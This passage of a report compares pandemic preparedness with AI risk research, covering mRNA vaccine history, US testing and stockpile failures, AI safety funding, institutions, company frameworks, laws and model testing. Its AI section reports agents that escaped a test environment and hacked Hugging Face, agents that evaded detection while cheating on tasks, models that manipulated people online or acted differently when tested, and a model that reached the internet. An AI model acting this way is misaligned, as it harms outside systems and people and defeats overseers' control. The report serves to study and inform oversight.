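This defense works well for the list of gaps but less well for the ranking. A single score lets a high mark for laboratories offset a low one for access to doctors, although a sick person needs both. NTI's co-chair, Sam Nunn, had also recommended the Index to citizens as a way to hold their governments to account. An American who used it that way in early 2020 would have concluded that the US government was doing better than any other. The claim that the items on the list are necessary also needs evidence, and for most individual items the pandemic provided little either way.

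### A vaccine trial in nine weeks

On January 11, 2020, the virologist Zhang Yongzhen in Shanghai released the genome of the new virus through an Australian colleague, without waiting for official permission. On March 16, a volunteer in Seattle received the first dose of a vaccine developed by the American company Moderna and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Reaching a human trial normally takes years, but Moderna and the NIH did it in about two months because researchers had already solved two hard problems.

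One was the shape of the spike protein, which a coronavirus uses to enter a cell. The spike starts out folded like a loaded spring and snaps into a longer form as the virus fuses with the cell. Antibodies against the loaded form are generally better at blocking infection, but a spike made for a vaccine tends to snap early, so the immune system learns to recognize the wrong shape. NIH scientists and their university partners solved this problem while working on Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a coronavirus disease first identified in 2012. They held the spike in its loaded form by replacing two neighboring building blocks of the protein with proline, which is unusually stiff. *Promoting versatile vaccine development for emerging pandemics* notes that the same change stabilizes the spike of the 2003 SARS virus. Once researchers had the genome of the COVID-19 virus, they could make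 the change at the matching place, positions 986 and 987.

The other problem was how to make the vaccine quickly. Messenger RNA (mRNA) carries a cell's instructions for building a protein. An mRNA vaccine contains the instructions for the spike, which the recipient's cells produce. A manufacturer can target another virus by changing the sequence and keeping most of its process. But RNA breaks down easily, and cells treat foreign RNA as a sign of infection. Over several decades, researchers learned to reduce that reaction by chemically modifying one of RNA's building blocks, and to protect the RNA inside tiny droplets of fat. The first human trials of an mRNA influenza vaccine in these droplets began in 2015, according to *An Update on mRNA-Based Viral Vaccines*. Before COVID-19, American regulators had never approved an mRNA vaccine for any human disease.

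### Who had paid for the research

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, began funding RNA vaccines in November 2011, starting with Moderna and the German company CureVac. It wanted to protect soldiers quickly from a natural or engineered disease for which nobody had stockpiled a vaccine. The NIH, the Gates Foundation and drug companies followed. *Biological and Immune Responses to Current Anti-SARS-CoV-2 mRNA Vaccines* puts the disclosed investment at about $1 billion within a few years, some of it aimed at cancer. BARDA became the main funder of mRNA research on viral vaccines, according to *Balancing Innovation and Equity*, and CEPI helped pay for the first batch of Moderna's COVID-19 vaccine. Pfizer and the German company BioNTech had started working together on influenza in 2018.

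Much of the useful work was done for other purposes. The US government founded the NIH's Vaccine Research Center in the 1990s to develop an HIV vaccine. Its scientists learned to stabilize viral proteins while studying respiratory syncytial virus, which hospitalizes many children every winter. Preparedness funding sped up the mRNA vaccines, but it built on decades of ordinary medical research that nobody had justified by the risk of a coronavirus pandemic.

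Coronavirus research suffered from the usual loss of interest. By 2016 a team in Houston led by Peter Hotez had manufactured a vaccine against SARS, but couldn't raise the money to test it in people because SARS had disappeared. The vaccine might not have worked against COVID-19, but a human trial would have provided useful safety data in January 2020. MERS still had no licensed vaccine in March 2024, according to *Protein nanoparticle vaccines induce potent neutralizing antibody responses against MERS-CoV*.

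In large trials, the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines prevented about 95 percent of symptomatic cases. The US government had ordered hundreds of millions of doses before it knew these results, so manufacturers could begin production early. Regulators authorized both vaccines in December 2020. Researchers at Imperial College London later estimated that COVID-19 vaccines prevented about 14 million deaths in their first year of use. But about 300,000 Americans had already died when vaccination began.

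### Tests, masks and plans for influenza

The CDC sent its COVID-19 test to state laboratories in early February 2020, but most of them couldn't use it because one component was faulty. Many university and hospital laboratories could have made their own tests, but under the rules for a declared public health emergency, they first needed authorization from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA relaxed that requirement on February 29. Around that time, Cameron and Nuzzo wrote that the CDC had until recently tested fewer than 500 people, while South Korea and Japan had tested tens of thousands.

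South Korea had learned from its failure with MERS, which killed 38 people there in 2015. The government afterwards changed the law so that regulators could quickly approve companies' tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, officials met with manufacturers to ask for a test, and regulators approved the first one about a week later. Rose and colleagues found that countries with previous cases of SARS or MERS had fewer excess deaths during roughly the first 300 days.

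Supplies were short as well. The American stockpile, still depleted from 2009, held about 12 million usable N95 masks, which filter out fine particles. The health department estimated that the country could need 3.5 billion in a severe pandemic. The department had also recognized the need for more ventilators, and in 2010 it hired a small Californian company to design a low-cost one. A larger manufacturer bought the company in 2012 and later withdrew from the contract. The government started again with Philips in 2014, but none of those ventilators had reached the stockpile when COVID-19 arrived.

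Planners in most countries assumed that the next pandemic would be influenza, which was reasonable because influenza had caused the pandemics of 1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009. Hospitals and masks are useful against both influenza and COVID-19. But influenza passes from one person to the next in about three days, so planners saw little point in tracing everyone a patient had met. COVID-19 took closer to five days, which gave tracers more time. Planners also expected to have antiviral drugs from the start and a vaccine within about six months, but at first there were no drugs for COVID-19.

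In mid-February 2020, English health officials could trace the contacts of only about five new cases a week. On March 12 the British government stopped contact tracing and stopped testing people outside hospitals. It later set up a new system run largely by private companies, which Baum and colleagues criticize for relying on telephone calls and ignoring experienced local tracers. In 2024 Britain's official inquiry concluded that the country had prepared for the wrong pandemic.

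Even obvious risks, such as the danger to people in nursing homes, got too little attention. By August 13, 2020, nursing homes and other long-term care facilities accounted for more than 40 percent of American COVID-19 deaths, according to the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank.

Some failures were political decisions. On February 25 Nancy Messonnier, a senior CDC official, warned that disruption to everyday life might be severe. The stock market fell, President Trump was furious, and the White House took control of public communication about the virus. Trump later contradicted health officials about masks and unproven treatments, while states adopted very different policies. In Britain, leaving the European Union had taken up much of the government's attention.

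### Was the capacity missing or unused?

NTI argued in April 2020 that the United States had plenty of capacity but hadn't fully used it, and that effective leadership was crucial. Its critics Baum and colleagues agreed, citing the CDC's well-trained epidemiologists, whom politicians prevented from applying their knowledge. Think Global Health instead blames a longer failure under several presidents. *Sociopolitical Diagnostic Tools to Understand National and Local Response Capabilities and Vulnerabilities* combines the two explanations, arguing that earlier cuts in public health funding made a poor response partly predictable and that erratic political decisions made it worse.

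The United States lacked the capacity to supply enough masks. In January 2020 a Texas manufacturer offered to restart idle production lines that could make about 1.7 million N95 masks a week, and the health department didn't take up the offer. That was a mistake, but eight weeks of production would have added only about 14 million masks, less than half of one percent of the estimated need. Only years of earlier spending could have filled the stockpile.

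Testing fits the other explanation better, because the United States had excellent laboratories but its own rules kept many of them from helping. Yet the government could have found and changed those rules before the pandemic, as South Korea did. The Index rated the United States highly for detection partly because it had so many laboratories, but in February 2020 it mattered more whether they were allowed to test anyone. A country's capacity includes permission to use its laboratories, which has to be arranged in advance. The Crimson Contagion exercise had exposed similar confusion about authority only months before the pandemic.

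Countries with lower scores show how much decisions mattered. New Zealand ranked 35th and Vietnam 50th, and both kept deaths very low in 2020 by closing their borders and isolating cases early. Tens of thousands of people then died in Vietnam in 2021, when a more contagious variant arrived before most of the population was vaccinated. Vietnam's early decisions had given it time, but it still needed vaccines that other countries had developed and mostly kept for themselves.

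The United States had those vaccines first, but Ledesma and colleagues ranked it 41st of 57 high-income countries for age-adjusted excess deaths, where first place means the fewest deaths. Most of the countries that did better had lower Index scores for laboratories, planning and emergency response. Much of the American failure must therefore have come from how the government used its capacity, or from needs that the Index barely measured.

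## How AI risk research is funded, organized and judged

COVID-19 tested pandemic preparedness almost everywhere at once, but AI risk research has had only small tests so far. The most serious of these came in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI was evaluating AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks by themselves, for instance by running programs. The agents broke out of their test environment and hacked another company. By then the field had far more money and staff than in 2022, but companies still did much of the research on the risks of their own products.

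### Harms that have already happened

OpenAI reduced its models' safeguards to test how well they could hack. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got around the controls that isolated them, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had told them to attack Hugging Face. Bengio said in *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* that agents in recent incidents had escaped to cheat on their assigned tasks and had tried to avoid detection.

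Anthropic has had incidents too. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, mentions Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet, and says the Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of OpenAI agents. Benton thinks Anthropic avoided an incident that bad partly through luck. On December 4, Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed that their agents escaped test environments and hacked other systems.

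These incidents did little damage compared with what AI risk researchers fear. They are strong evidence that a company can lose control of a test, but weaker evidence about the risk of catastrophe, because OpenAI had deliberately weakened the safeguards. Still, researchers had predicted this kind of behavior for years, and critics can no longer call it purely hypothetical.

### Estimates without an agreed model

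AI researchers estimate risk mostly by asking one another for their opinions. They have no record of past catastrophes like the craters astronomers count, and no machine specification like the ones quantum engineers work from.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey, which reached 2,778 researchers in late 2023. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Other respondents, chosen at random, answered a narrower question about the same outcome happening because humans couldn't control AI, and their median was 10 percent. The outcome can't be more likely to happen from one cause than from all causes combined, so the wording of the question must have greatly affected the answers.

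Forecasters with good records are much less worried than AI experts. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI experts gave a median 3 percent chance of extinction from AI by 2100, while superforecasters, who had done unusually well at predicting world events, gave 0.38 percent. Months of argument barely narrowed the gap. Both groups also underestimated how fast AI would improve. Superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, that an AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which happened in July of that year. According to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, gave a much higher personal estimate of extinction risk in September 2026, more than 10 percent within a decade, though he judged current models low-risk.

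The closest thing to a model is a chain of conditional probabilities. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith estimated the chance of each step toward a catastrophe by 2070, assuming the earlier steps had happened:

- People can build AI systems that plan and act well enough to be dangerous: 65 percent
- They have strong reasons to build them: 80 percent
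- Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive: 40 percent
- Some of these systems seek power in harmful ways: 65 percent
- This grows until humanity as a whole loses power: 40 percent
- The result is an existential catastrophe: 95 percent

The product is about 5 percent. Doubling the two 40 percent figures, which many researchers would find reasonable, raises it to about 21 percent. A list like this helps two people find where they disagree, but every number in it is a judgment. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent.

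Forecasts of when such systems will arrive also differ. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would beat 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster said 2047. The field's largest funder is planning for the possibility that AI will transform society within a few years.

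### Money that depends on AI companies

That funder is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, whose money comes mainly from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* lists its recent commitments. The AI column covers technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field.

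| Year | AI safety | Biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $168 million | $30 million |
| 2025 | $351 million | $65 million |
| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | Over $150 million so far |

The 2026 figure for AI is more than three times what NASA requested for planetary defense that year. But commitments are larger than annual spending because many grants last several years. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep untrustworthy models under control, is getting more than $70 million over two years. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, is getting $68 million over three years. The largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organization led by Geoffrey Irving.

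Coefficient Giving has also made its decisions faster. A typical grant now needs approval from one person besides the staff member who investigated it. A $10 million grant to the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, took 12 days from the first conversation. The foundation says its main constraint is now staff time.

Much more money may be coming. Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026 at a record valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80 percent of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price. The company also plans to put 5 percent of its shares, or about $75 billion at that valuation, into a public benefit fund. Most of this may not go to AI risk research. *How AI giants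 will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that Anthropic intends to keep its safety research inside the company and use the fund for other kinds of giving. OpenAI's nonprofit foundation owns 26 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth about $130 billion in October.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, points out that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth. Redwood, for example, was one of two groups that OpenAI asked to investigate the Hugging Face attack. It gets its money from Coefficient Giving, which is funded largely by Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor in Anthropic. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asked several people close to the field how likely AI companies were to lose about 80 percent of their value within two years. One relayed a 10 percent estimate from Anthropic's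 model Claude and thought it was, if anything, too low. Another suggested that the money might matter less in that case, presumably because AI would be advancing more slowly.

A less visible danger than a crash is that donors who own AI shares may hesitate to pay for campaigns to slow AI companies down, because they get richer when the companies move quickly. The published grants contain no evidence that this has happened, but they wouldn't include proposals that people never made.

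Governments provide a smaller share. Britain gave its AI institute an initial £100 million, and in the autumn of 2026 Canada and Germany committed more than $200 million to LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded in Montreal to design AI that obeys safety instructions and doesn't deceive people. Companies don't publish comparable figures for their own safety work, but OpenAI's new monitoring of its models gives some idea of the scale. It adds about 20 percent in computing costs, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

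### How many people do this work

*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimated that the equivalent of 1,100 people were working full time on AI safety in September 2025, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research and 500 worked on policy, advocacy and related subjects. The author found organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, then estimated their staff numbers from their websites.

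That total is almost certainly too low. A reader from the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley said it had 18 technical staff, not the 10 in the analysis, and noted that many Chinese groups and university researchers were missing. The company figures were especially small, at 40 technical staff for Anthropic, 30 for Google DeepMind and 15 for OpenAI. A Bloomberg columnist later counted about 373 safety staff at four AI companies, including around 200 at OpenAI, but this was still only 3.4 percent of the four companies' employees. The two counts clearly used different definitions, since much of what a company calls safety work, such as stopping a chatbot from giving harmful answers, also makes a product easier to sell.

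### Public institutions

Britain founded its AI Safety Institute in November 2023, when it hosted the first international summit on AI safety, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Its staff test new models, often before release, and study how to make safeguards harder to defeat. AI companies give the institute access to their models voluntarily, and it can't stop a release.

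The American counterpart is part of NIST, the agency that ran the competition for post-quantum algorithms. It also began as an AI Safety Institute, and in June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the 2025 headcount, it had about ten people working on AI safety, compared with 75 at the British institute. As with planetary defense, a government has made a very small office responsible for a large problem, though this office can borrow specialists from the rest of NIST.

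The International AI Safety Report is meant to give governments a shared account of the evidence. Bengio leads the work, more than 100 experts contribute, and about 30 countries nominate advisers. The first full edition came out in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the UN climate panel's reports, it summarizes research without recommending policies, and it records disagreements instead of settling them. Bengio also campaigns for AI companies to slow down, which makes his position a little awkward, but the large panel makes it harder for his opinions to determine the findings.

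No international body can inspect an AI company or order it to stop. In October 2026, about 400 scientists, including Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, called for an international regulator and for companies to make serious breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*). On November 23, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera. By comparison, countries took ten years to revise the International Health Regulations, even though SARS made the negotiations more urgent.

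### Company rules

AI companies wrote their own safety rules before governments did. In September 2023 Anthropic published a policy with "AI Safety Levels", which it described as loosely modeled on the US government's biosafety levels. Those four levels govern laboratories that handle dangerous germs and range from an ordinary workbench to sealed rooms where staff wear suits with their own air supply. Anthropic's policy likewise required tighter security and stronger safeguards for more capable AI models.

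Health agencies write the biosafety levels, but Anthropic writes the safety levels for its own models and can change them. It originally promised to halt development if it couldn't control the risks of its models. It has since removed that promise, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two thresholds, High and Critical, for each kind of danger. OpenAI says it won't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A model that reaches Critical requires safeguards even during development. For hacking, Critical roughly means that the model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. A group of senior staff recommends what to do, but OpenAI's leadership can reject the advice, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

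In August 2026, OpenAI reported early evidence that a forthcoming model, Astra, might reach the Critical threshold for hacking. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited this and the Hugging Face attack as signs of growing risk, and OpenAI began rewriting the framework. Rewriting the rules as a model approaches a limit is reasonable if the old rules were inadequate, but it also gives the company a chance to relax a rule that has become burdensome.

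OpenAI argues that a company acting alone falls behind its competitors. It now supports mandatory national requirements and recently proposed that all leading developers agree to stop at certain levels of ability until they can show that their safeguards work. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that the proposal doesn't specify the first threshold or how a company would pass the check.

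### Laws and government powers

| Rule | What it asks of developers | What the government can do |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | Seek fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| EU AI Act, with enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Assess and reduce "systemic" risks from the most capable models | Evaluate models, restrict sales and impose fines |
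| US framework, since June 2026 | Give the government early access to top models, voluntarily | Nothing under the framework itself |

The California law resembles the disclosure rules for Y2K, since it mostly requires companies to describe what they do. In May 2026 OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet the California and EU requirements. The framework covers hacking, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It applies mainly to released models and only in some cases to internal ones, although the Hugging Face attack came from an internal test.

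The European Union has the strongest formal powers. The Next Web reported in August that the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with €20 billion in sales, the maximum would be €600 million. Some lawyers think the law's research exemption protects companies from penalties for accidents during testing. If the Commission opens its investigations, they should show whether those lawyers are right.

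American policy is less formal and harder to predict. An executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government can examine top models up to 30 days before release. The order says it doesn't create a license. But on June 12 the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI later limited the release of another model at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that this amounts to licensing in practice. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about the framework, according to The Information, so outsiders can't tell what standards a model must meet.

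A new US government group called the Super Intelligence Force held its first meeting in October. Hashim and Irwin (2026) report in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that the group ordered a study of the risks in hacking, biology and control of AI models, and assigned the Pentagon official Emil Michael to set up incident reporting.

### Testing models

Most tests are called "dangerous-capability evaluations". The testers give a model tasks that would matter in a real attack, such as finding a flaw in a copy of widely used software, and measure how often it succeeds. A low score may mean that the model lacks the ability, or only that the testers gave it poor tools or too little time. Models can also sometimes detect that they are being tested, and may behave better because of it. The Hugging Face attack showed that testing a very capable model can now endanger other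 people's computers. Y2K testers moved their work to separate machines for a similar reason, but the software they tested did not search for ways to break out.

As models pass more of these tests, developers can no longer argue that a model is safe because it is too weak to do harm. They need evidence that their safeguards would hold. A safety case organizes this evidence into a structured argument. It might start with the claim that a model can't cause serious harm during training, and divide it into smaller claims: that the model can't reach the internet, that monitors would detect an attempt, and that staff could stop it in time. Each smaller claim needs its own evidence, and a reviewer can challenge any of them.

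Nuclear power and aviation already use safety cases, which are arguments that a system is safe, and AI developers have openly borrowed the method. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls rigorous safety cases an aspiration, because new abilities can appear unexpectedly as models improve. AI developers lack the decades of data on part failures that engineers have when they certify a reactor, and they have little data even on the previous model.

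In November OpenAI set out its current precautions in *Managing frontier AI risk*. During research, models stay in isolated environments, and the most advanced training runs have no live internet connection. Once OpenAI's staff use a model, the company tests its behavior and monitors it closely. After release, it adds protections against misuse by customers. A central system can cut off a training job's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop. OpenAI introduced some of these measures after pausing the training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1. It had paused them because a research model had gained limited access to the internet.

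Anyone could test the algorithms in NIST's competition and publish the results. Outsiders can similarly test a released AI model, but they can't check the 35 seconds, or most of what happens before release, unless the company invites them. OpenAI invited Redwood and METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, to investigate the Hugging Face attack.

### Leave or stay

In September 2026 the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could threaten human survival and that the companies were rushing ahead without adequate protection. Others had left with similar warnings, but this time important staff members who remained at Anthropic publicly agreed, according to *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026). Two weeks before Coxon resigned, Benton had left Anthropic's safety team to join METR. By early October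 David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had also quit and called the company's culture "broken", Digital Market Reports wrote. OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when it needs to.

On October 8 Bengio asked others to follow. Bengio (2026) argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing a dangerous race, partly because it sometimes conflicts with the goal of getting the next model ready to sell. He admits that he once dismissed such dangers because he wanted to continue work he loved. He also repeats Coxon's description of employees as resigned to the race continuing and focused on making their own part of it safe.

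Bengio concedes that company staff have far more information and resources than anyone outside. They can study the strongest models months before the public sees them, and can change how the company trains these models. If the most cautious people leave, less cautious ones will probably replace them. Current staff can also report problems that outsiders would never hear about.

Benton replies that competition makes every company spend too little on safety, and that a few careful employees can't change this. That is a good reason to doubt that staff can slow a company down, but a weaker reason against staying to work on containment, because the companies have the models and computers. People whose job is to tell the public how dangerous a model is have a stronger reason to leave, since they will be easier to believe if the company doesn't pay them. Bengio is not a neutral adviser either, because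 LawZero is trying to recruit the same researchers.

Some critics distrust the whole field. Anthropic's founders and some employees have close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to identify which causes do the most good per dollar, and the Trump White House has attacked it sharply. The public seems more receptive. In an AP-NORC poll published in October 2026, 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast and 8 percent too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, 73 percent were at least somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. People who tell pollsters they are worried may not vote on the issue, but political donors appear to have noticed the concern. Leading the Future, a campaign group that began with more than $100 million to oppose AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter, while groups favoring AI safety became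 a major source of election money.

### Searching the older fields for precedents

AI risk researchers have studied the older fields. For AI Impacts' *Preliminary survey of prescient actions* (2020), one researcher spent about half an hour on each of some 20 cases and scored them from 0 to 10 on how closely they resembled early work on AI. Lead time counted for nearly half of the score, and a lack of feedback for almost a quarter. Leó Szilárd's efforts on nuclear weapons, the benchmark, scored 7.24. Open Quantum Safe, a project that develops post-quantum software, scored 6.80, and Y2K scored 5.76. The researcher also tried to score the first PQCrypto workshop but couldn't find enough information.

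The scores are very rough, but they suggest that people preparing for other dangers nearly always had some way to learn whether they were on the right track. AI Impacts thought that useful feedback might be common, in which case AI researchers would get some too, or that AI might be an exception because the first serious failure could be too large to recover from. The incidents of 2026 support the first possibility for containment, since OpenAI tightened its test environments and monitoring afterwards. They provide little evidence about systems capable enough to prevent people from making such corrections.

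Researchers have also borrowed the tabletop exercise. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group in California, runs games in which players play the roles of governments, AI companies and AI systems as the technology improves. Like Dark Winter, these games are less useful for predicting events than for exposing confusion, for example about who has the authority to shut a system down.

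## Which lessons apply to AI and which do not

The best-studied precedent for AI risk research is Leó Szilárd's campaign over nuclear weapons, and it isn't very encouraging. Katja Grace examined it for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI risk, and MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarizes the results. Szilárd correctly predicted that a nuclear chain reaction was possible and could produce a bomb thousands of times more powerful than any existing one, but his actions achieved much less. In 1934 he secretly patented the chain reaction, which neither kept the idea secret nor got the military interested. He later persuaded many physicists to hold back their results on fission, until the French physicist Frédéric Joliot-Curie published his own and several governments started weapons programs. The secrecy probably slowed Germany's project, but that project was far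 behind for other reasons. Szilárd and Albert Einstein also alerted President Roosevelt in 1939. He set up a committee, but it doesn't seem to have caused the later American rush to build the bomb.

AI Impacts looked for other cases that met its criteria for early action, such as a novel danger, a complicated prediction and little concern among leading scientists. Antibiotic resistance came closest, scoring 7.11 to Szilárd's 7.24. *Alexander Fleming, Antibiotic Resistance, and Relevant Lessons for the Mitigation of Risk* (Stewart, 2023) then examined that case at length. Fleming, who discovered penicillin, warned in his 1945 Nobel lecture that patients who took too little of it would make their microbes resistant. Two years later, after consulting Fleming and three other scientists, the British Parliament restricted the sale of penicillin.

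In 1949 researchers found by accident that antibiotics make livestock grow faster. American regulators licensed antibiotics for animal feed in 1951, and the British Parliament allowed it in 1953, although its members knew about resistance. A government report recommended a partial ban 16 years later. Stewart notes that Fleming, unlike AI researchers, could study bacteria in a dish and had the agreement of most experts. Even so, the early success in restricting the drug by law didn't last once somebody found a profitable use for it. AI companies already know how profitable their product is, so rules for them will face that pressure from the start.

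The four fields suggest six more practical lessons, and some of them suit AI much better than others.

### Tying the work to what institutions already want

Dreier found that asteroid hunters got more money when their search could help astronauts. RNA vaccine researchers got some of their funding because the Pentagon wanted to protect soldiers. AI risk researchers can likewise seek funding for work that serves a funder's own goals. Companies want agents that follow instructions, and governments want models that foreign spies can't steal. Research on either might also help prevent a loss of control over AI.

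Funders choose which problems get worked on, which can distort a field's priorities. Project BioShield bought anthrax vaccine while companies working on coronaviruses had no guaranteed buyer. With AI the distortion could be worse, because many governments mainly want to have the technology first. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the UN General Assembly in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins". An official who believes that will gladly pay to protect a model from Chinese hackers, but probably not for research that might conclude nobody should train the next one. Safety research that makes agents more reliable also makes them easier to sell, so some of it may speed up the race.

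Researchers could take this money for the work that both sides want and fund the rest from elsewhere, much as a separate budget line finally paid for the astronomers' asteroid-hunting telescope. AI risk research already has a separate source in Coefficient Giving, so it needs this money less than astronomers did in 2005. But a foundation can't give researchers access to unreleased models or the authority to stop a release, so an alliance with a government or a company is more useful for those things than for its money.

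### Inviting outsiders to attack

NIST's competition exposed broken ciphers before anyone depended on them, and ordinary computer security has a similar record. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan point out that software companies have long paid outsiders to report flaws. For years, free programs have also been able to find some kinds of flaws on a scale no person can match. Attackers can use these programs too, but defenders know their own systems better and have gained more from them.

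A cipher, however, stays the same while people study it. Cryptographers needed more than four years to break SIKE and Rainbow, but an AI company may replace its best model within months. Some AI models can also detect that someone is testing them, which a cipher can't do. People also learn less from a successful attack on a model. NIST could discard SIKE once it was broken. If someone tricks a model into helping with a crime, the company can train it to refuse that request, but nobody knows how many similar tricks would still work.

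In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that training a model can prevent its misuse. Their example is a model asked to write a persuasive email. The model can't distinguish a salesman from a thief, because the harm depends on how the email is used. They would put most of the defenses elsewhere, such as in filters that catch fraudulent messages.

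It therefore makes more sense to invite attacks on the safeguards around a model, which can stay in use through several generations of models. These include its isolated test environment, the software that monitors it, and the written argument that both are good enough. Researchers can also assume the model is hostile, play its part themselves, and look for ways past the monitors, so it matters less whether the model behaves well when it detects a test. But people can try only the attacks they think of, and a more capable model might find others. Companies would also have to publish their safeguards in far more detail than they do now, as NIST required of entrants to its competition.

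### Deadlines and liability

*Y2K: Successful Practice for AI Alignment*, an essay on the forum LessWrong by someone who works on programming tools, presents the Y2K repairs as an example worth repeating and gives the world's response to COVID-19 "a solid F". It suggests several reasons for the difference. Y2K had an end date. The fault didn't adapt to the repairs, whereas a virus can mutate to evade a vaccine. Anyone could also set a computer's clock forward to see what would happen without repairs, and one reader thought this must have been the decisive advantage.

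The essay also describes pressure from private companies. By 1997 most audit firms had told their clients to get critical systems certified, and Visa was preparing to fine banks up to £10,000 a month until their systems could handle the new dates. Another reader added that companies had about three years to budget for a one-time Y2K repair. Governments had about three weeks in March 2020 to choose pandemic restrictions that everyone then had to keep following.

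AI has almost none of these advantages. Forecasts of when it will match human professionals range from a few years from now to the middle of the century. Y2K programmers knew how to repair a two-digit year and could test the repair by setting the clock forward. Nobody has a method that reliably gives a very capable AI model the goals its developers intended, and tests on today's models show only roughly what a stronger one will do. If a government ordered companies to make their models safe by 2030, they would probably produce a lot of compliance documents without making the models safe.

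Liability seems more promising because a court doesn't need to predict anything, but somebody still has to prove what caused the harm. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast transportation, where investigators can usually trace an accident to a faulty product, with social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm the companies have done. They expect some uses of AI to resemble transportation and others to resemble social media.

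Liability also works poorly for the largest disasters, because a company can't lose more than it is worth and nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone. Suppose a company worth $1.5 trillion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk each year of causing $20 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $20 billion a year, but the company's own expected loss is only $1.5 billion, so fear of a lawsuit would justify less than a tenth of the precautions the public might want.

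Governments can still set deadlines for things that companies know how to do, such as reporting an incident or letting inspectors in. For things companies don't yet know how to do, governments could use a trigger instead of a date, as Neustadt and Fineberg suggested for the swine flu vaccine. A company would have to install specific safeguards before training a model past a set level of ability. The companies' own safety rules already work somewhat like this, but a company can rewrite its rules when a model gets close to the limit. An AI trigger would be as firm as the Y2K deadline, which no one could postpone, only if someone outside the company set it and measured the model.

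### What near misses have produced

People who worry about AI often hope for a "warning shot", an accident bad enough to make governments act but small enough to survive. AI Impacts' *Examples of Warning Signs* (2023) reserves that term for global catastrophes and calls a lesser event that raises concern a "warning sign". By that definition, the Hugging Face attack was a warning sign.

Past events have had very different effects on international agreements:

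| Event | Harm | International result |
|---|---|---|
| Three Mile Island nuclear accident, 1979 | Too small to measure | No treaty; voluntary safety reviews |
| Discovery of the ozone hole, 1985 | Higher risk of skin cancer | Treaty to phase out the chemicals responsible, 1987 |
| Chernobyl nuclear accident, 1986 | About 30 deaths within three months; fallout across Europe | Two treaties within five months |
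| SARS, 2003 | Nearly 800 deaths | Revised health regulations, 2005 |
| Fukushima nuclear accident, 2011 | An estimated 130 later cancer deaths | Action plan with no legal force |
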